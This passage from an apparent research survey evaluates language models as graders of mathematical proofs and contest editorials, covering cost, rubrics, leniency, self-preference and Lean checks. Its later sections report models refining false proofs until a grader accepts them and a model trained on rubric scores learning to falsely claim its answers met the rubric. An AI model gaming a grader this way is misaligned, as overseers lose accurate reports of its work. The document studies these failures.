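The experts for *QEDBENCH* spent more than 1,000 hours on just over 1,300 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes each. Zyska and colleagues' instructors needed one to two hours to grade a research proposal and write comments on it. Dekoninck and colleagues' graders worked much faster. They finished 5,062 proofs in four weeks, an average of about 15 a day for each grader, including second gradings. They overlooked some errors, as might be expected at that pace.

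Few people are qualified to grade the hardest solutions, so money alone does not solve the shortage of graders. Hadhoud and colleagues had only one expert for their 22 editorials. Schmitt and colleagues need each question's author to grade every new model's answers, and expect that some will no longer have time. They fill in missing grades with estimates from a statistical model, based on how well the language model did on other questions and how hard the question was for other models. Their comparisons may therefore include estimated scores.

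*ProofLoom* (2026), a study of translating mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, saves expert time by bringing in a second expert only when the first disagrees with a model. One expert and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol separately rate each translation from 1 to 7. If the ratings match, the expert's rating stands. If they differ, a second expert reads both assessments and decides.

A simple calculation shows why this is attractive. Suppose graders only decide whether a proof is correct, experts are wrong 5% of the time, the model is wrong 15% of the time, and all of them err independently:

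| Arrangement | Expert gradings per proof | Wrong final grades |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| One expert and a model, with a second expert if they differ | 1.19 | 1.7% |
| Two experts, with a third if they differ | 2.10 | 0.7% |

The model removes about two-thirds of the errors while adding 19% to the expert work. On a scale with more points, it would save less work because exact matches are rarer. Two experts gave the same score to only about half of Ospanov and colleagues' proofs, so a model and an expert would probably disagree on many proofs, and each of those would go to the second expert. Calling the second expert only for gaps of two points or more would reduce the work, but smaller gaps that matter could go unnoticed.

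The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic. If the expert and the model miss the same subtle flaw, their ratings match and nobody checks the proof again. The method also doesn't measure agreement between experts, since the second expert sees only disputed cases and knows both earlier ratings. Sending the second expert a random tenth of the undisputed proofs as well, without the earlier grades, would address both problems. In the example above, this would add only about 0.08 gradings per proof.

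## Using a language model as the grader

The experts for *QEDBENCH* spent roughly 45 minutes on each proof. In a test by Grayzel, an open-weight model graded olympiad proofs for about a sixth of a cent each. Whether these grades are useful depends on how researchers set up the grader, especially what information they give it.

### What the grader sees

A model grader always receives the problem and the written solution. Researchers can add a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. Ma and colleagues tried all four combinations with six models on the 435 proofs in ProofBench, which experts had scored from 0 to 7. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

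| Model grader | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

With both documents, o3's error fell from 1.680 to 0.964. Its average over-scoring fell from 0.92 points to about zero.

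The marking scheme on its own helped every model more than the reference did, and adding the reference to the scheme improved only o3's grading. The addition raised the average score that each of the six models gave by 0.3 to 0.8 points. With the scheme alone, o3 had been too harsh by an average of 0.38 points, so the increase cancelled its error, but four of the other models had already been too generous. Perhaps a grader that has a complete proof is more likely to fill the gaps in an incomplete one, though the experiment did not test this.

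A grader without a scheme has little basis for deciding what partial progress is worth. Without context, o3 scored proofs that experts had given 0–2 points an average of 1.7 points too high. It also scored proofs in the 5–7 range about 0.8 points lower than it did with context, so its scores bunched in the middle. Some of the scheme's benefit comes from the grader using the same scheme as the experts.

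Most problems come without a marking scheme. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one from solutions posted on a forum, and measured what each part of the procedure contributed. They used two sets of proofs, one from 2025 olympiads and one for IMO shortlist problems. The first row of this table is a baseline derived from the spread of the experts' grades.

| Set-up | Average error, 2025 olympiads | Average error, IMO shortlist |
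|---|---|---|
| Giving every proof the average grade | 1.87 | 1.68 |
| One request, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| With a similar reference | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| With a similar reference and a rubric made from it | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| The same, with points for milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Milestones are intermediate results that a proof has to reach, whichever approach it uses. Most of the improvement came from the rubric, and a similar reference alone barely helped on the 2025 olympiads.

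The baseline row shows that the plain grader was poor at assigning partial credit. Giving every proof the average grade would have produced a smaller error. The grader did separate complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, but it graded the incomplete ones inaccurately because it almost never gave a score below 3, even to proofs with no progress.

More context can also hurt a weak model. When Ospanov and colleagues supplied a reference solution and marking scheme, most models' scores agreed more closely with the human scores, but those of GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed less. These smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content.

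### Which model to use

Ma and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that the choice of model matters far more than context. DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme was closer to the experts than o3 without one. With the scheme, all the models except the older GPT-4o were within 0.3 points of each other.

Price is not a good guide either, at least for pass-or-fail decisions. Grayzel gave each grader the problem, a reference solution and a general rubric, but no marking scheme for the particular problem. These are the results on 200 proofs:

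| Grader | Raw agreement | Kappa | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.875 | 0.716 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.855 | 0.680 | $32.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.860 | 0.664 | $0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default reasoning) | 0.840 | 0.655 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.795 | 0.568 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 0.715 | 0 | $0 |

The open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored within five percentage points of the two expensive models. The kappas show that all five graders did far better than a grader that fails every proof.

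The reference may be what lets cheap models grade about as well as expensive ones. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models without a reference or a marking scheme. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so guessing scores 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 87.7% and the weakest open model, Qwen3.5-35B, reached 76.6%. The open models rejected correct proofs about as often as the expensive ones did, but accepted flawed proofs 13 percentage points more often on average. Grayzel suggests that a reference saves the grader some work. That is plausible, but comparing the two studies doesn't prove it, because they used different models and measures.

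A model's good result on one set of proofs is weak evidence that it will grade another set well. On the full set of 1,000 proofs from which the 200 came, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest kappa of the three open models and Gemma-4-31B had the lowest. When Grayzel repeated the test on ProofBench, the order reversed completely, with a kappa of 0.730 for Gemma and 0.609 for DeepSeek.

Longer reasoning helps some models but not others. GPT-OSS-120B's raw agreement rose from 0.72 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.84 at its highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about four times as much reasoning at its high setting as at its default, but its agreement didn't change.

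### Instructions and extra steps

The wording of the grading prompt can affect results more than the choice of model. Naik and colleagues tried three prompts, one of which required a strict check of every step. With that prompt, the models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they rejected so many correct ones that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a step-by-step check can miss the overall structure of an argument, which sometimes resolves an apparent local inconsistency.

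They also found two characteristic ways in which a model accepts a bad proof. Sometimes it repeats the faulty step word for word and approves it. Other times it invents the missing justification and grades the repaired version. One of their prompts uses this second tendency by telling the model to try to repair the proof and to mark it incorrect if it needed any repair. This resembles the written repair that would help human graders judge an error's severity.

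More elaborate grading procedures often bring no improvement. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a model to score open-ended answers. The best was a single prompt containing one rubric, which reduced average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse. Automatic prompt optimisation also underperformed, partly because it overfitted to the artificial examples used to tune it. The tasks were student essays, biology questions and attempts to make models produce harmful content, and Dev and colleagues warn that they can't establish how far the result generalises.

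Ma and colleagues found much the same on proofs for procedures that only add steps. They had models first label a proof correct or incorrect and list its errors, then use those notes to score it. This lowered o4-mini's grading error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Having o3 criticise its own grading and then give a final verdict reduced its grading error by only about 0.05.

*RefGrader* found that a five-step procedure was far better than a single request. Its extra steps add information, such as other people's solutions and a division of the points, whereas the steps that failed on ProofBench only reworked what the model already had. A researcher with a good marking scheme should therefore start with one plain prompt. Without a scheme, it is worth using the extra computing to make one.

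### Combining several gradings

The same model can give the same proof different scores on different runs, so researchers often combine scores from several runs. Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times on each proof, with the reference solution and marking scheme. Taking the median of the five scores reduced the average error from 0.981 for a single run to 0.926. They use this method as their final grader, ProofGrader.

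The gain is small because the runs tend to make the same mistakes. Let E be the typical error of one run, measured as the square root of the average squared error, and let c be the share of the squared error that all runs have in common. The typical error of the mean of n runs is then

E × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

For o3, E was 1.265 and the mean of five runs had an error of 1.169. Solving for c gives about 0.82, so more than four-fifths of the squared error was repeated in every run. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would only reduce the typical error to about 1.14. This is a rough estimate, because the published errors are averages over problems, but it shows why running the same grader fifty times would waste money.

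Other studies also found little benefit from repeating the same grading. In Ospanov and colleagues' tests, taking the most common of 16 grades raised weighted kappa by only about 5% over a single grading, though they used a setting that makes a model's output less random. In all but one of their set-ups, Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent gain from averaging repeated runs. Averaging the grades from four different set-ups worked better, presumably because different set-ups share fewer mistakes than repeated runs of one. On the IMO shortlist, it gave an error of 1.11, compared with 1.19 for the best single set-up.

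Combining different models is another way to get less similar errors. Grayzel expected a majority vote of the three cheap graders to be the safest choice. On the full 1,000 proofs, the rule for combining them mattered mainly for the kind of error it allowed:

| Rule | Raw agreement | Kappa | Passed proofs that experts also passed | Good proofs that it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 0.873 | 0.717 | 81.5% | 81.2% |
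| Majority of three models | 0.863 | 0.711 | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| All three must pass it | 0.879 | 0.725 | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Failing every proof | 0.659 | 0 | – | 0% |

The majority vote was no better overall than the best single model. Requiring all three models to agree looks slightly better, but the difference is within the margin of error. Before grading the 600 proofs not used in earlier exploration, Grayzel recorded a prediction that the unanimous rule would win on them, but it only tied. On both those proofs and ProofBench, the unanimous rule still passed fewer bad proofs than the majority vote and rejected more good ones. It therefore suits a researcher who will publish or build on whatever passes, while a majority vote suits one who wants to discard as few good proofs as possible.

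Requiring repeated runs to agree on a pass can help even with one model. When a proof counted as passed only if GPT-OSS-120B passed it on all three runs, raw agreement was 0.888, compared with an average of 0.851 for single runs. This model tends to pass too many proofs, and the rule removes passes that occur only by chance. The rule would do little for a model that is already strict.

Naik and colleagues combined the answers from different prompts. They ran one general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and passed a proof if at least 8 of the 12 answers accepted it. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs that received the same verdict three times in a row rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The prompts had been tuned on another model and another set of proofs, so the improvement does not come only from fitting them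 to the test.

Some of the remaining disagreement may not be due to grader error. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which the unanimous rule and the experts differed, without showing it either grade. Its grades agreed with the experts on 22 and with the models on 18. Many of these cases depended on judgements such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The models' limited grading scale also contributed to the disagreement. Of the 45 proofs that the models wrongly passed, 32 had an expert grade of 4 or 5, scores that the models could not give.

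### Leniency

Most of these graders are too generous without a marking scheme, by amounts that vary widely between models. Ospanov and colleagues tested graders on 48 proofs with planted errors, giving them all the reference and marking scheme and taking the most common of 16 grades. On average, Kimi-K2.5 scored the proofs 2.15 points too high, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored them 0.62 too low. Their MABGrader method, in which the model has to argue for each possible score, cut Gemini 3 Pro's average overscoring to 0.34 points but made Qwen3.5-27B almost a point too harsh.

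*GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in graph theory, shows how lenient grading affects comparisons between models. The table gives the share of each model's proofs that a model grader accepted and the share that human experts accepted.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Model grader | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 27% | 12% |
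| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 0% |

A grader that accepts 17% of all bad proofs, whoever wrote them, and never rejects a good one would explain most of the table. Mistral Large 3 has 88% bad proofs, so its score would rise by 15 points, to 27%. GPT-5 has only 19%, so its score would rise by 3 points, to 84%. A few good proofs wrongly rejected would bring that down to the observed 82%. This account doesn't require special leniency toward weak models, and it is simpler than the benchmark's explanation that the grader is easier on short, plausible proofs that are wrong.

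On either account, close agreement on a strong model's average doesn't show that the grader can detect bad proofs, because the strong model wrote few of them. For Mistral Large 3, the experts would have rejected at least 15 of every 27 proofs the grader accepted.

A grader may also favour proofs from its own model family. Ma and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 over-scored their own proofs, while o3 did not:

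| Grader | Bias on o3's proofs | Bias on Gemini's proofs | Bias on R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

All three graders scored Gemini's proofs more generously than o3's, by about 0.7 points for the o3 and R1 graders and 1.5 for Gemini. So perhaps half of Gemini's apparent preference for its own proofs isn't favouritism but comes from something in the proofs that made every grader more generous. Gemini also wrote the marking schemes, which may have made its arguments easier to match to them. The other 0.8 points could be real self-preference, which is more than enough to change a ranking.

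Model graders can also be too harsh. In the teaching-assistant study by Mahinpei and colleagues, the two human graders gave the same rubric level to 86.7% of students' answers. A grader built from three instances of o3-mini matched the graduate assistants on 67.3% and the undergraduates on 62.7%. On the last of the five linked parts, the humans agreed on 93.3% of answers, but the model agreed with each of them on only 33.3%.

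The model often found a real mistake but penalized it more heavily than the assistants did. It also lowered grades for skipped steps that the course allowed and for approaches that differed from the instructor's solution. The assistants knew the course's unwritten conventions, which the model could have applied only if they were written into the prompt. The study covers one problem and an old model, so it mainly shows that model graders are not always lenient. On answers with major errors, the assistants often found the model's written comments useful even where they disagreed with its grade.

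A constant bias is the easiest fault to correct. Experts can grade a small sample, and researchers can then subtract the average difference between the model's scores and the experts' scores. Training can also remove most of the bias. After Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on artificial flawed proofs, its average over-scoring on such proofs fell from 3.23 points to 0.27. But its weighted kappa was still only 0.35, so it had learned roughly how high to score but still did not distinguish well between better and worse proofs.

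### Why averages look better than single grades

Luong and colleagues built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and used it on proofs from 14 models. Across the models, the grader's average grades correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones. But when they asked models to place individual proofs in one of four levels, the best model was right only 54% of the time.

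They give two reasons for the gap. Averaging over 30 problems cancels much of the error, and in the single-proof test the graders had no reference or guidelines. A short calculation with o3's errors on ProofBench separates the two effects. Split a grader's error into a constant bias b and a part s that varies from proof to proof. If the varying parts are independent, the typical error of an average over n proofs is

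√(b² + s²/n)

Without context, b was 0.92 and s works out at 1.66. With the reference and scheme, b was about 0 and s was 1.27. For one proof and for an average over 30, this gives:

| | One proof | Average over 30 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 1.90 | 0.97 |
| Reference and marking scheme | 1.27 | 0.23 |

Averaging alone halves the error but can't reduce it below the bias of 0.92. Context removes the bias but leaves most of the variation between proofs, so an accurate average needs both.

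Correlation doesn't reveal the bias at all. The experts' average scores for the 14 models on the advanced problems had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With that spread, the expected correlation is

1.2 / √(1.2² + s²/30)

which is 0.97 without context and 0.98 with it. A grader that was almost a point too generous to everyone would therefore still produce an impressive correlation. Nearly all of the high figure comes from averaging, and from comparing models of very different ability. The best of the 14 earned 65.7% of the points on the advanced problems and several earned less than 5%.

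The correlation is lower among more similar systems. If the standard deviation across systems were 0.3 points instead of 1.2, the correlation for the same grader with context would be only 0.79. Luong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across 170 internal systems, perhaps because many of them were close in ability. When a developer compares two versions of one model, the grader's error in the difference between two 30-problem averages is about 0.33 points, nearly 5% of the scale, so a smaller improvement could be grader error.

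The calculation also assumes that the bias is the same for every model. Averaging over more problems would not remove the extra points that Gemini 2.5 Pro gives its own proofs.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models as graders of answers about solar cells. Grading the answers over several rounds of batches instead of in single batches changed 4% of 1,508 verdicts, or about 60. Overall agreement with the correct verdicts moved by only 1.1 percentage points, because many of the changes offset each other. The choice of batching therefore matters less to someone who needs only the total than to someone who relies on individual verdicts.

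When a grader is used to choose the best of several proofs of the same problem, a constant bias does no harm, because it raises every score equally, but errors on individual proofs matter a great deal. In Ma and colleagues' best-of-16 test, on 29 problems, the proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for the correct-or-incorrect grader. Always choosing the best proof would have given 4.62. The correct-or-incorrect grader can't rank two proofs with the same label, even if one deserves a 5 and the other a 7. ProofGrader also did better than having the model compare the proofs in pairs, which takes 120 comparisons per problem if every proof is compared with every other.

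The proof with the highest grade is more likely than average to be one that the grader has overrated, so the grade used to select a proof should not also be used to measure its quality.

### What researchers do now

The larger comparisons of proof grading used no graders newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have appeared since and may well grade better, but researchers who worked on the 2026 olympiads still kept people involved wherever the result mattered.

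For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used a jury of several models followed by manual review, explaining that the biases of model graders can make comparisons unreliable. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on Nemotron models, used a model jury to track how its system's proofs improved during the search at the 2026 IMO. The official graders then gave the submitted proofs 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff.

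*Magenta* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex the official marking scheme and several reference solutions for the 2026 problems, and had a former IMO medallist mark the same solutions independently. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* instead had medallists review a model's audits. Reviewing audits saves time, but a reviewer who starts from the model's list of errors may overlook errors that are not on it. Independent marking takes longer, but it lets researchers measure how often the model and the medallist disagree.

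## Checking the grades against outside evidence

Two graders can agree and both be wrong, so their grades also need a check that does not depend on a grader's opinion. For editorials, the contest's own tests can serve as this check.

### Editorials and their programs

Hadhoud and colleagues report these results for the programs based on the 22 editorials:

| Expert's grade for the editorial | Program accepted | Program rejected |
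|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 3 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 7 |

All seven "incorrect" labels went to programs that failed. If the expert had assigned the labels at random, this would have happened only about once in 1,400 tries. The diagnoses also matched the test results fairly well. Of the five programs based on a wrong algorithm, four gave wrong answers, as the form predicts, and one crashed.

The tests are an independent check only if the expert graded the editorials before seeing the results. In a comment on Keep the Ordering, the expert blames an inefficiency in the implementation, and so may have looked at the program as well as the editorial.

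For the 19 models in the full study, the correlation between Gemini 3 Pro's correctness label and passing ranged from 0.39 to 0.79. The same measure, the phi coefficient, can be calculated for the expert's table:

φ = (12 × 7 − 3 × 0) / √(15 × 7 × 12 × 10) = 0.75

For some models, then, Gemini 3 Pro's labels tracked the verdicts about as closely as the expert's did on the small sample.

The lowest correlation is not very informative because it comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which had only two accepted programs out of 83. Gemma-3-27B also had two, but its correlation was 0.70. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro labelled three of Llama's editorials and one of Gemma's correct, and that one of these editorials from each model led to an accepted program. The two extra "correct" labels for Llama therefore account for the whole difference in correlation.

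### Why grades and verdicts differ

Besides the program for Keep the Ordering, two others failed even though the expert judged their plans sound. DeepSeek-R1's program for Easygoing Workplace was too slow, and GPT-5's program for Fickett's Conjecture crashed. Some failures like these are expected, since GPT-5 failed on 17% of the 83 problems even when given the official editorial. But a single failed program isn't enough to tell whether the code or the grade was wrong.

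Giving the same editorial to several coding models would help separate the two. When Hadhoud and colleagues swapped editorials between models, a weaker model sometimes turned a stronger model's plan into code more successfully than the stronger model had. The models should come from different developers if possible. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang and colleagues found that models' faulty programs tended to fail the same tests, especially when the same model had written them.

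The opposite mismatch is less common. A small share of programs passed even though Gemini 3 Pro had judged the plan wrong. Either Gemini 3 Pro had rejected a sound plan, or the coding model, which also had the problem statement, had repaired a faulty one. Models don't reliably make such repairs. GPT-OSS-120B solved 41.0% of the problems when it coded directly, but only 31.3% when it had to write an editorial and follow it.

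Verdicts can also help assess disagreements between graders. Gemini 3 Pro rejected three editorials that the expert accepted. If these were the three whose programs failed, its labels would match the verdicts on 21 of the 22 editorials, compared with 19 for the expert. If all three programs passed, its labels would match on only 15. The published totals fit either case.

### The effect of problem difficulty

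A model is likely to get both the plan and the program right on an easy problem and both wrong on a hard one. Grades and verdicts would therefore be correlated even if the grader had judged only how hard the problem was.

We can estimate the size of this effect from the published pass rates. Hadhoud and colleagues divided the problems into thirds by how many human teams had solved them. Working from its own editorials, DeepSeek-R1 passed 88.5% of the easiest third, 39.3% of the middle third and 13.8% of the hardest. A grader could call an editorial correct, without reading it, whenever the problem is below a certain difficulty. For each model, the table uses whichever of the two possible cut-offs works better.

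| Model | Correlation from difficulty alone | Correlation for Gemini 3 Pro's label |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Gemini 3 Pro's labels are clearly more informative than difficulty, but for DeepSeek-R1 the margin is small. Hadhoud and colleagues use difficulty to explain why longer editorials tended to fail. Difficulty must also explain part of the result for correctness labels. A better test would compare different models' editorials for the same problem to see whether those labelled correct pass more often.

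### What a computer-checked proof settles

A written proof can't be run on test files, but a person or a model can translate it into the proof-checking language Lean. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true as stated in Lean. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes the need for a separate check that this statement matches the original claim.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with the theorem that every continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum. Lean accepts three versions as well-formed statements:

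| Version | What it states | Can it be proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If K is not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | Yes |
| Missing condition | The same, but K may be empty | No, because an empty set contains no x |
| Swapped order | If K is not empty, then for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes, trivially, by taking x = y |

Graders would discover the missing condition when every attempt at a proof failed. They would miss the swapped order, because Lean would accept a one-line proof of the resulting statement, which has nothing to do with maxima. Graders should therefore worry most about formal statements that are too weak.

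*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes several of these failures during the development of an automatic translator. Each new safeguard let the next failure through. An empty file compiled without errors, and so did a file that defined a "congruent number" as anything at all, one that had the right definition but no theorem, and one that left out half the statement.

Formal proofs released with published work can also omit the main theorem. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, OpenAI released Lean code for about 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. The main theorem of one of these papers is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary, so it does not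 confirm the conjecture.

Checking the statement can take a lot of work. The Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. If a reference statement exists, a program can try to prove the two equivalent, but a failed attempt may only mean the search was too short.

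Even when the formal statement is faithful and Lean accepts the proof, the written proof may be unsound, because the Lean proof may take a different route. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can blow up. If so, the formal proof would still stand, but it wouldn't show whether the written argument deserves full marks. Hansen also argues that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, but this worst-case result doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

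When a Lean-based system checks a written proof, a rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance. *LeanSide* (2026) tested one such system on 137 written proofs that experts had also reviewed. The system very rarely passed a faulty or incomplete proof. But it rejected 27% of the 56 proofs that the experts considered fully correct, marking 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete.

Lean also doesn't assess the quality of a proof, so readers have to judge it. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) had six models compare earlier and later versions of 218 contributions to Lean's mathematics library. Human reviewers had sent back the earlier version and accepted the later one. The models preferred the accepted version 63.5% to 80.8% of the time.

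### Agreement without accuracy

When several model graders disagree, the rubric may be unclear, and an obvious remedy is to rewrite the disputed criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether such rewriting also brings the graders closer to human judgement.

Han and Kim used five model graders, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google. The graders first applied 75 criteria to a small set of texts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria they disagreed on most, without seeing any human grades. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria under the same instructions. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance, and counted a change in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

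| Dataset | Texts | Change in alpha between graders | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 400 news summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 (Kendall's tau) |
| HealthBench | 1,000 medical responses | −0.012 | −0.023 (macro F1) |
| USR Topical-Chat | 360 dialogue replies | +0.027 | +0.005 (Spearman's rho) |

Only the rise in alpha on SummEval, from 0.577 to 0.646, met the criterion. Agreement with the experts on SummEval barely changed, and the interval for the change (−0.037 to 0.021) makes a large gain unlikely. Rewriting the control criteria left alpha almost unchanged but produced slightly better agreement with the experts (tau of 0.516, compared with 0.494), although the difference could be due to chance.

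Han and Kim's explanation is convincing. An unclear criterion has several possible readings, and the graders' answers alone don't show which one the human experts intended. When a model rewrites the criterion using only those answers, it picks one reading, and the graders then agree on it whether or not it is right. In proof grading, a rewritten rule might lead every grader to treat a missing example as a minor gap when the experts meant it to be fatal. Disagreement between models is still useful for finding unclear criteria, but an expert should decide what those criteria mean.

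The texts in this experiment were not proofs or editorials, and the effect appeared in only one of three datasets, but other evidence also suggests that graders share mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language models never beat the most accurate single grader and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points. This comparison somewhat favours the single grader, because the researchers picked it using the same data.

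Close agreement between a model grader and people can make a false conclusion more likely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality. With ratings on a scale, the risk of finding a nonexistent difference could be greatest when the model agreed closely with people. This is probably because even a slight bias can produce a statistically significant difference when there is little random error. The paper recommends always correcting a model's scores with a sample of human grades.

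### Solutions refined against a grader

Many systems for solving hard problems have one model write a proof and another model, the grader, criticise it, then repeat until the grader accepts the proof. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this process can settle on a false proof, because each revision removes whatever the grader objected to until the grader no longer finds a serious fault.

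Huang and Yang built a system that accepts a proof once its internal grader has passed it five times in a row. When Luong and colleagues ran it on 30 advanced problems, it returned proofs with perfect internal marks for 28 of them. A grader that had the reference solutions marked most of these proofs completely wrong, and human experts gave the system a score of 24%.

Dang and colleagues got a very different result when they ran the system themselves. It finished 15 of the 30 problems, and an outside model grader gave full marks to 14 of those proofs and zero to the other. They warn that this grader misses some of the errors Luong and colleagues found. Another likely reason for the difference is that Luong and colleagues allowed up to 100 runs per problem and stopped when one succeeded, which gives a bad proof many more chances to be accepted.

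The one false proof that Dang and colleagues found shows how this can happen. It included a statement that it was incomplete and established only two partial results. The internal grader passed it in 6 of 20 trials, apparently because the grader checked only whether the partial results were true. With the statement removed, the grader passed it in none of 20 trials. At a pass rate of 30%, the probability of five passes in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. But if each of 100 runs produced one such proof, the chance that at least one would pass five times in a row would be about 22%.

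A grader that agrees well with people is not necessarily the best one to refine proofs against. Dang and colleagues compared a deliberately strict grader, which had no reference solution, with a standard one that did:

| | Strict grader | Standard grader |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a proof that people had marked 5 or below | 17.2% | 31.7% |
| Rejected a proof that people had marked 6 or 7 | 26.1% | 6.2% |
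| Chose the right one of four levels | 28.1% | 59.4% |

The strict grader looks much worse on the last measure. But wrongly rejecting a proof is less serious than wrongly passing one, because it only adds another round of work instead of ending the search with a flawed proof.

Their own system also takes a doubtful claim out of the proof and asks fresh copies of the model to prove both the claim and its negation. Without this step, the score fell from 55% to 34.3%, even with a generous computing budget for every problem. Human experts graded two full runs without knowing the outside model grader's marks, and their grades largely matched. Refinement therefore doesn't necessarily widen the gap between model and human grades.

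Training a model on a grader's scores creates the same risk on a larger scale. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as a sum:

score = true quality + the grader's biases + random error

Training can raise the score through the grader's biases alone. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to claim that its answers met the rubric even when they lacked the required derivation. The affected answers averaged 0.83, but only 0.42 when a model regraded them under instructions not to reward such claims. The regrading may have been too strict, so the true inflation could be smaller.

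In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems, using a small model as the grader. Without extra safeguards, the grader's scores climbed sharply while accuracy on the test problems peaked early, even though the grader could see the right answers.

### When wrong solutions become rare

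On the 22 editorials, Gemini 3 Pro rejected six of the seven that the expert considered wrong and passed 12 of the 15 that the expert considered right. Suppose it kept exactly these rates while the solutions improved:

| Share of solutions that are wrong | Kappa | Share of rejections that are mistaken | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.61 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.38 | 68% | 1.9% |
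| 5% | 0.24 | 82% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.06 | 96% | 0.2% |

If 50 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, the grader rejects about 43 of the wrong ones and 190 of the 950 correct ones. About four in five of its 233 rejections are therefore mistaken, even though its ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones has not changed.

As models improve, a pass from this grader becomes more trustworthy and a rejection less so. Someone looking for the remaining errors would have to review 233 rejected solutions to find 43 wrong ones. Half the rejections would be correct if the grader wrongly rejected about 4.5% of sound solutions instead of 20%. Requiring two graders to reject a solution would achieve roughly that if their mistakes were independent, but it would catch 37 wrong solutions instead of 43. Since model graders tend to make the same mistakes, the gain would be smaller in practice.

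The average score becomes misleading too. If a share θ of the solutions is right, the grader passes

0.8θ + (1/7)(1 − θ)

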